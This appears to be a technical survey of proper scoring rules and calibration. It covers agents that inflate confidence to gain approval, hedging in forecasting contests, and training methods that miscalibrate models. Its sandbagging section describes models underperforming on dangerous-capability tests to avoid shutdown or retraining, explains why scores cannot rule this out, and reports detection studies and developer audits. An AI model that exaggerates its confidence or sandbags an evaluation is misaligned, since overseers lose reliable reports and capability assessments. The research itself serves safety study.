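A forecaster may also gain directly from what the report says. A consultant who gives a project a high chance of success is more likely to get the contract, and an AI agent that sounds confident is more likely to get permission to act. In the simplest case, the forecaster receives a bonus of γ times the report on top of a Brier reward with weight β. Leaving out the part that no report can change, the forecaster maximizes

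−β(r − p)² + γr

The slope of this expression is −2β(r − p) + γ, which is zero at

r = p + γ/(2β)

If γ/β is 0.2, a forecaster who believes 0.7 reports 0.8. In units where β = 1, this lowers the expected score by 0.01 and adds 0.02 to the bonus. Even a tiny bonus changes the report, because the loss in expected score grows with the square of the gap between report and belief, while the bonus grows in proportion to that gap. If γ is negative, so that the forecaster gains from looking weak, the same formula gives a report below the forecaster's belief.

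This distortion is fairly harmless if the reader knows about it. Under the Brier rule, every forecaster whose report stays below 1 adds the same amount, and the reader can subtract it. Under the logarithmic rule, the shift depends on the report and is largest near one half, but a reader who knows γ/β can still work backwards to the belief. Recovering the belief is harder when the bonus comes from a decision with a cut-off.

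### Approving an agent's actions

In one example, an overseer lets an AI agent act without human review only if the agent reports a high enough chance of success. The overseer gains 2 if the action succeeds, loses 3 if it fails, and gets 0 by refusing permission, so the break-even chance of success is 0.6. The agent knows its chance of success p, receives a Brier reward with weight β, and values permission at γ, with γ/β = 0.04.

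If the overseer approves every report of 0.6 or more, an agent with a lower belief p can raise its report to 0.6. This lowers its expected score by β(0.6 − p)² but gains it γ, so the agent benefits whenever the gap between p and 0.6 is smaller than √0.04, or 0.2. The overseer therefore approves agents with beliefs down to 0.4, where each approval loses 1 on average.

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, show that the overseer can fix this by moving the bar. Since agents will stretch their reports by up to 0.2, the bar should be 0.2 above the break-even point, at 0.8. An agent that believes 0.6 is then indifferent between reporting honestly and claiming 0.8. The claim is worthwhile only for agents with higher beliefs.

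| Agent's belief | Report with the bar at 0.6 | Approved? | Report with the bar at 0.8 | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.35 | No | 0.35 | No |
| 0.45 | 0.60 | Yes | 0.45 | No |
| 0.55 | 0.60 | Yes | 0.55 | No |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | Yes | 0.80 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | Yes | 0.80 | Yes |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | Yes | 0.85 | Yes |

With the higher bar, the overseer makes the same decisions as if it could read the agents' beliefs. Lovén and Tarkoma call this bar the reserve, and prove that it works for every strictly proper rule. The reserve is the report at which an agent exactly at the break-even point would lose as much expected score as permission is worth. For the Brier rule, this is the break-even point plus √(γ/β). With the same figures, the reserve is 0.8 for the Brier rule and about 0.73 for the logarithmic rule. An overseer who used 0.8 with the logarithmic rule would wrongly turn away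 agents with beliefs between 0.6 and about 0.68. The overseer does not need to know how common different beliefs are among the agents to set the reserve.

The overseer can also use a gradual threshold. With these figures, the chance of approval could rise in a straight line from zero for a report of 0.7 to one for a report of 0.8, and the overseer would still approve exactly the right agents. A gentler slope would lead to mistakes, but the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall in steepness, so it is small when the slope is only slightly too gentle.

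The decision is right, but many of the reports are false. Every agent with a belief between 0.6 and 0.8 reports 0.8, so no correction can recover what each one believed. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that any rule that approves the right agents has this effect. This does no harm when the gate's only output is permission, but it matters if somebody else uses the number. Lovén and Tarkoma give as examples a clinician reading a triage score, an insurer setting a premium, and an analyst averaging many forecasts that all err in the same direction.

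Lovén and Tarkoma build on earlier work by Boutilier, who restores honesty by adding a payment that offsets the expert's interest in the decision. Here, the overseer would charge the agent exactly γ each time it grants permission. Lovén and Tarkoma assume it cannot, because an AI agent has no budget and its training has already fixed its rewards. They also show that the charge would make the agent's reports honest but would not improve decisions, as long as a suitable bar exists.

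A suitable bar does not always exist. Permission must be worth no more than a break-even agent, whose belief is 0.6, expects to lose by claiming certainty. Under the Brier rule, that loss is β(1 − 0.6)², or 0.16β. If permission is worth 0.25β and approval requires a report of certainty, agents with beliefs as low as 0.5 will claim to be certain. The overseer can still keep out everyone below 0.6 by approving only 64 percent of these reports, chosen at random, because that reduces the expected value of claiming certainty to 0.16β. But it then refuses 36 percent of the agents it would like to approve. The logarithmic rule avoids the problem because an agent with any doubt expects an infinite loss from claiming certainty.

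The most demanding assumption is that the overseer knows γ/β. If the true figure were 0.09 instead of 0.04, agents with beliefs as low as 0.5 would clear the bar at 0.8, and if it were 0.01, agents with beliefs up to 0.7 would be shut out. For a trained model, this ratio depends on how training weighed accuracy against getting permission, and nobody may have measured it. The theoretical model also covers only a single encounter, in which the overseer announces the rule first and the agent reports one number about one yes-or-no outcome. An overseer who deals with the same agent repeatedly could threaten to withdraw its permission, but would need a lot of data to detect inflated reports. Halving the size of the inflation roughly quadruples the number of outcomes needed.

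In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, a companion paper, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) describe the choice this leaves for an agent facing a task it cannot do reliably. The agent can pick the best action, report its confidence honestly and ask for permission; pick the best action and exaggerate its confidence; or settle for a safer, less useful action that it can honestly be confident about. It cannot be as helpful, honest and independent as possible at the same time. They tested their predictions on language models using best-of-N sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, and found the expected exaggeration in three families of open-weight models. Because this procedure selects directly for the reward, the result is good evidence that such a reward favours exaggeration, but weaker evidence that a model would exaggerate of its own accord.

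### Contests with one prize

Forecasting tournaments usually give the prize to the contestant with the highest total score. Even if each score comes from a strictly proper rule, contestants want to maximize their chance of coming first, and a high average score is only a means to that.

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) analyze a contest between two forecasters over one event in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. Suppose one forecaster knows whether the chance of rain is 20 or 80 percent, while the other knows only that both are equally likely, and so believes 50 percent. If the chance is in fact 20 percent and the informed forecaster reports 0, the uninformed one can honestly report 0.5 and win only if it rains, which is 20 percent of the time. Tossing a coin to choose between reporting 0 and 1 raises their chance of winning to 35 percent,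 if ties are settled at random. The informed forecaster also has to exaggerate, because an honest report of 0.2 would beat the coin-tosser only half the time, while a report of 0 wins 65 percent of the time.

Exaggeration lowers a contestant's average score but makes it more variable, which helps anyone who would otherwise probably lose. Monroe and colleagues used the example of a forecaster who is far ahead to disprove the common view that this matters only in short contests and that honesty is best in the long run.

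Suppose that, for each of many events, this forecaster knows which outcome has probability 0.9, while everyone else always reports 0.5. A report of 0.5 always has a Brier loss of 0.25. Honest reports of 0.9 keep the forecaster's average loss below that as long as fewer than 30 percent of the events go the unexpected way, and reports of 0.7 raise that limit to 40 percent. The expected share is only 10 percent, so hedging protects the forecaster against a very unlucky run. Monroe and colleagues prove that, however many events there are, a forecaster in this position does better to hedge than to report anything close to their belief. The contest therefore has no equilibrium in which everyone is even approximately honest.

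The result shows how far the best report can be from the leader's belief when only winning counts, but hedging gives the leader only a tiny advantage. With 32 events, it lowers the leader's chance of losing from about 8 in 10,000 to about 5 in a million, and both figures shrink further with more events. A leader who placed even a small value on accuracy for its own sake would have little reason to hedge.

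Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants will both be approximately honest if they are fairly evenly matched and each is unsure enough how their scores will compare. One event can change the totals only slightly, and over such a small range a contestant's chance of winning rises almost linearly with their score. Maximizing the chance of winning is then nearly the same as maximizing the score. The possible error in any one forecast shrinks with the fourth root of the number of events, so halving it takes sixteen times as many events.

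Adding events can also undermine this result, because a long contest will reveal if one contestant is slightly better, and the two will no longer be evenly matched. With more than two contestants, each has to beat the best of the others, which again favours exaggeration. Monroe and colleagues note that winners of real contests have repeatedly reported exaggerating. They suggest showing contestants less of the leaderboard, so that contestants do not know when they are far ahead or behind. They also conjecture that a long contest still tends to pick the best forecaster, even if the forecasts are distorted. A leaderboard that ranks AI models by total score creates the same incentives if a developer cares mainly about first place.

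Awarding the prize by lottery can restore honesty, provided each contestant's chance of winning rises linearly with their score. With two contestants, for example, the organizer could set each one's chance at one half plus half the difference between their own average Brier reward and their rival's. But skill then has little effect on who wins. An honest forecaster with the leader's knowledge would beat a rival who always reports 0.5 only 58 percent of the time. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021) gives two mechanisms that make honesty optimal. One always gives the most accurate forecaster a better chance than anyone else. The other picks the best forecaster with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of events grows, but it guarantees honesty only if learning about one event would not change a contestant's beliefs about the others.

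## Deliberate underperformance on scored questions

Some tests give a model a reason to do badly. If a model scores highly on questions about biological weapons, for example, its developer may restrict it, retrain it or decide not to release it. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging. A strictly proper scoring rule does not prevent it. Under the Brier rule, a model that assigns probability p to an answer but reports r lowers its expected score by (r − p)². If the model gains more than that from looking weak, it does best to accept the lower score.

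### The price of looking ignorant

Suppose a test consists of 100 yes-or-no questions. A model's credence in "yes" is 0.95 on half of them and 0.05 on the other half, and these credences are well calibrated. Reporting them honestly would give the model an expected Brier loss of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 per question. Instead, it reports 0.5 every time. This adds (0.95 − 0.5)² = 0.2025, which brings the expected loss to 0.25.

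The false reports of 0.5 are perfectly calibrated, because half the answers are yes in the long run. Each report also has a loss of exactly 0.25 whether the answer is yes or no, so the model gets the same score on every question as a forecaster who knows nothing. The model would still be calibrated if it reported 0.5 on a random half of the questions and its real belief on the rest, and its expected loss would be about 0.15.

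The developer sees only the total loss, not how much of it comes from misreporting. A loss of 0.25 could come from a model that knows nothing and reports honestly, or from one that knows almost every answer and misreports. A loss of 0.0475 over many questions is much stronger evidence, because a forecaster without knowledge could achieve it only by extraordinary luck. A score therefore gives a lower bound on what a model knows, but never an upper bound. This is a problem for safety testing, where developers want to conclude from a poor score that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

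Changing the scoring rule does not help much. Under the logarithmic rule, reporting 0.5 with a belief of 0.95 lowers the expected score by about 0.49 per question. The rule's infinite penalty applies only to reports of certainty, and a model feigning ignorance moves its reports towards 0.5. Giving the score more weight increases the loss from misreporting, but to choose a large enough weight, the developer would have to know how much the model stands to gain from underperforming.

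### Training on the score and testing with it

If a developer trains the model on the Brier reward, the extra loss of 0.2025 per question can correct the behaviour. When the model happens to report 0.8 on a question where it believes 0.95, it tends to get a higher reward than it would for 0.5, and reinforcement learning makes such reports more common. This works only if the model sometimes makes a report closer to its belief. If the developer only tests the model, the score has no effect on later reports. The model might not value the score either, in which case a low score gives it no reason to report what it believes.

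Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that training can remove underperformance in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let them check that the model still had the ability. Further training on a single correct answer from the test restored full performance in every underperforming model, while training on other tests, where the model was not holding back, did not.

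This training used a correct demonstration, so the model did not have to discover a better answer itself, as it would if it learned only from a score. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a habit instilled with a password may be easier to remove than underperformance that serves a model's own goal. An improvement does not prove that the model was holding back, because the same training sometimes improved normal models too. Auditors in a blind exercise could not reliably tell the underperforming models from the others.

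### When a rational agent holds back

In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) work out when underperformance is the best strategy. Their agent chooses an action in each of a series of test tasks. Higher scores indicate more dangerous behaviour, and the agent is rewarded for exactly what the test measures. If its running total reaches a limit, the developer shuts it down, and it loses the points it has collected and the chance to earn more. If it stays below the limit, it can act freely for a fixed number of rounds after the test.

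Let h be the running total and F the value of the free rounds, which is their number times the average score of the agent's favourite action. Let s be the least by which the safest action improves the chance of passing compared with any other action. Let g be a bound on how much more another action could earn during the test. Once the total is close enough to the limit, the agent prefers the safest action if

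s(h + F) ≥ g

The left side is the value of the extra chance of survival, and the right side is what the agent gives up to get it. A longer or more rewarding future increases F, so the agent holds back in more situations.

Dyer and colleagues simulate a test of 50 rounds with five actions, whose average scores range from 2.4 to 78.4. Suppose the agent enters the last round with 150 points and must stay below 200 to pass, which would earn it 100 free rounds worth 7,840 points. It has a 10% chance of staying below the limit with the most dangerous action and a 97% chance with the weakest. After subtracting the points it would forfeit by failing, the agent can expect about 7,600 points from the weakest action and about 650 from the most dangerous.

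With a limit of 1,000, the optimal agent plays its favourite action for about five to ten rounds before switching to weaker ones. With a limit of 200, it switches sooner and mostly plays the weakest action. A statistical test based only on the scores distinguishes this agent from a truly weak one almost perfectly when the limit is lenient, but hardly at all when the limit is very strict and the agent has enough to gain by passing. Dyer and colleagues therefore suggest not letting the agent know how strict the limit is or how much freedom it might gain by passing.

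The model assumes an agent that has dangerous goals and understands its situation, so it is not evidence about whether any real system is like this. It does show why a penalty on each question is a weak deterrent. The total penalty for underperforming grows with the length of the test, while the gain from passing grows with the length of the deployment, which is usually far longer.

### Scoring worse than chance

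A very bad score can show that a model has information about which answers are right, because it could not be wrong so consistently without that information. If the model in the worked example reported 0.05 whenever its internal probability was 0.95, and the reverse, its expected loss would be 0.0475 + 0.81 = 0.8575. A forecaster who reported 0.05 and 0.95 at random would have an expected loss of only about 0.45.

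Neuropsychologists use the same reasoning to identify patients who feign an impairment. They ask a series of two-choice questions, and a patient who remembers nothing should get about half right. Someone guessing on 50 such questions would get 15 or fewer right only about once in 300 attempts. A score that low is strong evidence that the patient is deliberately avoiding the correct answers, but most people who feign an impairment score higher.

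Cacioli (2026) tried this test on three small language models in *Below-Chance Blindness*. The models answered 500 multiple-choice questions in each of four subjects, with ten options per question, so that guessing would give 10 percent. Cacioli told them to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker models. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject fell below chance, and the lowest accuracy was 15.6 percent. In a separate condition, the instruction was to pick the option least likely to be correct. The results for economics show the contrast:

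| Model | Normal accuracy | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.6% | 54.8% | 2.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 52.2% | 51.2% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.2% | 30.0% | 24.7% |

Qwen and Phi could avoid correct answers when the instruction spelled out the task, but mostly did not follow the request to underperform. Llama responded to the request by choosing option E or F 58 percent of the time, up from about 21 percent, largely regardless of which answer was right. Its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points on physics questions where the answer was E.

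Cacioli suggests looking for such shifts in the position of the chosen answers, and *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) pursues this idea. The models were far weaker than current leading systems and had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. A stronger model might identify the right answer and avoid it, which the clinical test can detect. But a model that reported 0.5 for every question would look exactly like one that was guessing.

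### Do models underperform on purpose?

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute argue that much of the evidence is weaker than it looks. They compare research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, seldom asked how often an impressive sign would occur by chance, and unconsciously prompted the animals.

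In the study that introduced sandbagging to the AI literature, researchers told a model to answer wrongly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model did so, although it gave the right answers under other instructions. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the model may simply have been following instructions. The experiment shows that a model can underperform deliberately, but not that it tends to do so without being told to.

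Another study they discuss comes closer to showing a propensity. The researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that scoring above 50 percent would prevent its deployment. Although nobody had told it to answer wrongly, it did worse than without this warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Still, the prompt supplied the goal and an obvious way to reach it, and Summerfield and colleagues object that playing a role in such a scenario reveals little about how a model would behave elsewhere.

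A later paper, *Propensities Please* (2026), measures the behaviour more carefully. It compares ordinary questions with questions that carry a warning about the consequences of a high score, and it counts a wrong answer as sandbagging only if a second model, after reading the full transcript, judges that the error was deliberate. But the prompt still includes an instruction to underperform covertly, so this measure does not separate sandbagging from obedience. A model's stated intentions can also be misleading. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models wrote that they would underperform on programming tasks and then produced correct code.

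The critique matters a great deal for understanding what models are inclined to do, but less for interpreting a low score. If a model underperforms because of an instruction, a role or a quirk of its training, its score understates its knowledge, just as it would if the model had a secret goal.

### What developers have observed

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has found deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, in several systems before their release. Its *Scheming research* page lists OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which sandbagged when this furthered their goals, and an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities, and that the goals in its prompt strongly influenced how deceptive it was. In March 2026, Apollo found only low rates of sandbagging in GPT-5.4.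 According to the news site Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, but in about 70 percent of the samples where it tried, it was completely wrong about what the test measured.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes a "lightweight" audit of transcripts from dangerous-capability tests. The audit covered 500 transcripts from tests on chemical and biological weapons, produced by a version of the model without the usual safety training, and 300 from cybersecurity tests. A grader model rated each transcript for signs that the model had considered or carried out sandbagging, and gave none more than 1 out of 10. Anthropic also found no sandbagging when it monitored the model's use within the company.

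Eight hundred transcripts should be plenty, because a model would have to underperform on many questions to change its overall result. The harder problem for the grader is recognising that an error is deliberate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that a monitor that sees only what a model does can hardly tell deliberate underperformance from a lack of ability, and that the model's written reasoning can help. But Astra's reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's did, and OpenAI found that Astra can underperform undetected when prompted to.

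Test results are also harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. When Apollo Research examined Astra for deception and sabotage, the model's reasoning mentioned the evaluation in 41 percent of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51 percent at the highest. OpenAI reports that Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour but did not consider them substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because of this awareness and the short time available for testing.

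## Why training on a proper score may miss the best report

A model can learn to report the wrong probabilities even if it has nothing to gain from looking weak. Strict propriety determines which report has the highest expected score, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find that report. The model may be unable to produce it, or the training algorithm may lead the model to a different one.

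### Models that cannot give the best report

Suppose a model receives an input x, which is 1 or 2 equally often, and the event has probability 0.6 in both cases. The best report is always 0.6. But this model can only report wx, where w is a number that training chooses. Its expected Brier loss exceeds the unavoidable 0.24 by

½[(w − 0.6)² + (2w − 0.6)²]

The slope of this expression is 5w − 1.8, which is zero at w = 0.36. The trained model therefore reports 0.36 when x = 1 and 0.72 when x = 2. Both reports are wrong, and they differ even though the true probability is the same for both inputs. The model's expected loss is 0.276, which is worse than the 0.25 from always reporting 0.5. More data would not help, because every other value of w gives a higher expected loss.

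Widely used methods have the same weakness. The user guide for scikit-learn, a popular software library, says that logistic regression gives well-calibrated predictions by default because it minimizes logarithmic loss. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. The true probability is 0 for inputs below −1, 0.5 for inputs between −1 and 1, and 1 for inputs above 1. Logistic regression has to fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so its reports are too high for inputs just below 1 and too low for inputs just above 1. It could report 0.5 for every input and be perfectly calibrated, but its loss would be higher because it would ignore the input.

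### When no easy improvement is left

The wx model's errors are easy to repair without changing the model, by replacing both of its reports with 0.6. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a model is close to calibrated exactly when no simple repair of this kind would lower its loss much.

Their post-processing gap is the largest reduction in expected Brier loss that anyone could achieve by changing each report r to r + η(r), where the correction η may change no faster than r does. Their smooth calibration error is the largest average value of (y − r)η(r) over all such functions η with values between −1 and 1. It is zero only for a perfectly calibrated model. The theorem says that

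(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error)

A correction η changes the squared error to (y − r − η)², which lowers the expected loss by twice the average of (y − r)η, minus the average of η². The first term is at most twice the smooth calibration error, which gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, suppose the average of (y − r)η is e for some function η. Using eη as the correction then lowers the expected loss by at least 2e² − e² = e².

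In the example, the repair adds 0.24 to the lower report and subtracts 0.12 from the higher one, which is just gentle enough to qualify. The gap is 0.036 and the smooth calibration error is about 0.08. A model can therefore be calibrated without being the best possible model.

A large neural network could make such a correction itself with one or two extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that training would probably have found the correction if it lowered the loss, and that this is why many modern networks are calibrated even though their predictions are far from the true probabilities. They present this as a heuristic, not a proof.

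The loss also has to be low on new questions. Suppose each training question appears once, the event has probability 0.6 every time, and a very flexible model memorizes the outcomes, so its training loss is zero. If it then reports 1 on 60 percent of new questions and 0 on the rest, in a pattern unrelated to the outcomes, its expected loss is 0.48, twice the 0.24 it would get by always reporting 0.6. Błasiok and colleagues give this explanation for the poor calibration of an earlier generation of image classifiers, which fitted small datasets perfectly. In *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, Futami and Nitanda (2025) bound the smooth calibration error by its value on the training data plus a term for the difference between training data and new data. They also derive conditions under which certain boosting methods and two-layer networks keep the total small.

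### From tokens to meanings

Language models are trained to predict the next token, but users care about what an answer means. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the theorem to meanings. They draw 50 answers to a question, group those that mean the same, and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70 percent. This confidence is a property of how the model answers, and the model never outputs it as a number.

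They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment based on this confidence would lower its logarithmic loss. For example, if the model is right in only 60 percent of the cases where its confidence is 70 percent, lowering the probability of every wording of its most likely answer would reduce the loss. But to make that adjustment one token at a time, the model must be able to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give a "Paris" answer. The researchers therefore expected good calibration from base models, which have had only next-token training, when they answer directly. They did not expect it after reinforcement learning, or when a model reasons at length before answering.

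More than 650 evaluations on mathematics and factual questions broadly agreed. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. Many models with further training were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were both trained with a proper loss. Both were better calibrated than a version trained on preferences between answers. Base models that reasoned step by step about mathematics were underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the 50 samples was well below 100 percent.

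Only the equivalence between calibration and the lack of a useful adjustment has a full proof. The claim that ordinary training removes all the easily learned improvements is still an assumption, although the experiments support it.

### How GRPO moves the target

Reinforcement learning introduces another problem, because an algorithm may change the rewards before it learns from them. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard method for training models to reason, works as follows:

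1. The model writes a group of outputs for the same question, such as 16 forecasts of whether it will rain.
2. Each forecast earns a reward, for example the Brier reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. It then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, plus a small constant ε that prevents division by zero.
4. It makes outputs with a positive result more likely and outputs with a negative result less likely, with a limit on how much one update can change.

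Dividing the rewards by their spread puts different questions on a common scale, which helps keep training stable. Subtracting the average first does no harm, because its only expected effect is to shrink the update slightly. But the division distorts what the model learns, because the spread depends on what happened. Suppose most of the forecasts put the chance of rain at around two thirds. Their rewards will be closer together if it rains than if it stays dry. Dividing by the spread therefore gives rainy days too much influence, and the model learns as if rain were more common than it is.

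Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, derive the size of this shift for any number of outcomes. Let q(k) be the probability of outcome k given the evidence, and let σ(k) be the standard deviation of the rewards when k happens. In a very large group, the average update pushes the model towards a report proportional to

q(k)/(σ(k) + ε)

instead of q(k). Suppose the probabilities of rain and no rain are 0.7 and 0.3, the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.2, and ε is close to zero. The two weights are 0.7/0.1 = 7 and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, so the target for rain is 7/8.5, or about 0.82.

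For a yes-or-no event, the shift grows as the model's reports move toward the target. Under any smooth, strictly proper rule, a small change in the report r changes the score in proportion to 1 − r if the event happens and to r if it does not. When the reports cluster tightly around m, the spreads of the score in the two cases are in the ratio 1 − m to m, and the odds of the target are the true odds multiplied by the odds of m. If a model already reports the correct 0.7, its target is about 0.84. Once its reports reach 0.84, the target is about 0.93. If the true probability is above one half, the target stays above the reports as they rise toward certainty.

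In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) had already observed this for yes-or-no outcomes. They simulated 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability, and trained a minimal model on the logarithmic reward. After training with GRPO, the model reported 0.99 for every category whose true probability was above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across groups of similar reports, was 0.239. Without the division, the ECE was 0.002.

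The language model Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern when trained to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. Its ECE was 0.292 when training divided by the spread and 0.036 when it did not. Two other common algorithms that do not divide by the spread had errors of about 0.04. Accuracy was 67 or 68 percent in every case, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

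Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with GLM-4.5-Air, a much larger model that searched news articles and then forecast real events, many with more than two possible outcomes. The Brier loss in this experiment is on Brier's original scale, from 0 to 2.

| Reward used in training | Division by the spread | Brier loss | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.01 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.52 |
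| Logarithmic | Yes | 0.779 | −2.13 |
| Logarithmic | No | 0.687 | −1.54 |

The division made both scores worse under both rewards, and raised the model's Brier loss above the 0.731 it had before training. One run with the division also produced more unusable answers, which received the worst possible score, but the difference remained when the researchers compared only valid forecasts. Accuracy did not differ significantly. The scores worsened mostly because calibration did, and the forecasts were too extreme.

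Leaving out the division is a simple fix, and these experiments strongly support it in forecasting. The supporting proof holds the evidence fixed and shows that the average update points in the right direction, but not that training reaches the right report. The formula for the shifted target also assumes that one outcome determines every reward in the group. When a model states its confidence in its own answers, some answers in a group may be right and others wrong, so the formula does not directly apply.

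Developers can also make a proper rule improper when they program it. Ye and colleagues avoid an infinite penalty by treating any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 in their logarithmic reward. A forecaster who is 99.95 percent sure then scores slightly better on average by claiming certainty, because the penalty for being wrong is the same either way.

### Reports the model seldom tries

As with sandbagging, reinforcement learning can correct overconfidence only if the model sometimes produces a better report. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models for their confidence in answers to mathematics problems. Each model's stated confidence was below 50 percent in fewer than 5 percent of its responses, and was mostly high even when the answer was wrong.

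They show that the push towards a given report equals the probability of producing it times the amount by which its expected reward exceeds the model's average reward. Suppose an answer has a 30 percent chance of being right, but the model reports 0.95 in 99 percent of cases and 0.3 in the rest. Under the Brier rule, the push towards 0.3 is about 0.004. If the model chose each report half the time, the push would be about 0.106, or some 25 times stronger. The model may therefore take a very long time to learn to report 0.3, even though it already does so occasionally and that report has the highest expected reward.

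Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, a method that adds a Brier reward for stated confidence to the reward for a correct answer. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell, but it did not get better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1 percent lower on a harder set of problems than on an easier set, while its average confidence was only 9.7 percent lower.

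They fix this by fine-tuning the model on examples before reinforcement learning. The examples are spread evenly across the range of confidence, and each target confidence combines how often the model solves the problem with whether this answer was right. This improved calibration under five reinforcement learning methods, with similar accuracy.

### Separate rewards for answers and confidence

When a single reward combines correctness and confidence, a correct answer with a badly chosen confidence may earn less than it should, and the algorithm applies that reward to the reasoning as well as to the confidence. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that improving accuracy conflicts with improving calibration in an overconfident model. If the model tends to be more confident when it is right, making right answers more common also raises its average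 confidence, which is already too high. Their proof treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed, although better answers would raise that accuracy and so narrow the gap between the two.

Their method, DCPO, has the model write its answer first and its confidence afterwards. Correctness alone determines the updates to the answer's tokens, and a separate reward determines the updates to the confidence tokens. They trained Qwen3-8B and averaged the results over five mathematics benchmarks:

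| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, rewarding only correctness | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR, with one combined reward | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

The separation clearly helped within DCPO, but DCPO's gain over RLCR was mostly in accuracy, since RLCR was almost as well calibrated with a combined reward. GRPO also reached 60.4 percent accuracy when the researchers took its confidence from token probabilities, so DCPO preserved accuracy more than it improved it.

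DCPO's confidence reward is not strictly proper, so the propriety theorem does not explain DCPO's low ECE. The reward is minus the absolute distance between the stated confidence and a target, which mixes the success rate of the whole group with the correctness of the individual answer. If the target were correctness alone, this would be the linear rule, which favours reports of certainty. If the two parts have equal weight and a model is right 70 percent of the time, the target is 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. A model that cannot tell which of its answers are right then minimizes the average distance by always reporting 0.85 rather than 0.7.

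Squaring the distance would remove this bias but not the bias from the group's success rate. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove that including this rate in the target pulls the best report towards the model's average success on the question. Suppose the model solves a problem 40 percent of the time, but the reasoning in one answer makes that answer 90 percent likely to be right. If the target gives equal weight to the answer's own correctness and the success rate of a group of eight, the best report is about 0.68. Mixing in the group's rate makes the training signal less noisy, but the best report then reflects less of what the model could know about each answer.

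Fan and colleagues also replace the written confidence with the relative probability of two reserved tokens. The algorithm can then calculate directly how to change the network to reduce the squared error, without the model first having to produce a better number. The reports spread over the full range, whereas written confidences collapsed to a few values under both RLCR and DCPO. But their method keeps the mixed target, so the reports are still pulled towards the average.

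### Questions that nobody scores

All these repairs concern questions that contribute to the score. A trained model's total reward depends only on its reports on those questions. In the example with inputs 1 and 2, a model that reports 0.6 for every input gets the same reward as one that reports 0.6 for these two and 0.99 when x = 3. If x = 3 were scored and its true probability were lower than 0.99, a strictly proper score would give the 0.99 report a lower expected reward than a report of the true probability, but x = 3 is not scored.

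A model can also do well on average across many kinds of question while making errors within each kind. Suppose a model reports 0.7 on equal numbers of mathematics and history questions, and is right on 60 percent of the mathematics questions and 80 percent of the history questions. It is perfectly calibrated on the mixture but off by 10 points on each subject. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore have to assume that no easy improvement remains on any individual test set, not just on the training data as a whole.

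Models often do generalize. For example, the benefits of Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning extended from mathematics to general reasoning. But generalization depends on the network, the data and the algorithm, and the theorem would still be true if models did not generalize at all.

### Correcting the reports afterwards

A developer can also correct the model's reports without changing the model. The usual method is to collect questions with known answers that the model wasn't trained on, then fit a simple function from its reports to the outcomes. For the wx model, that function would turn both 0.36 and 0.72 into 0.6.

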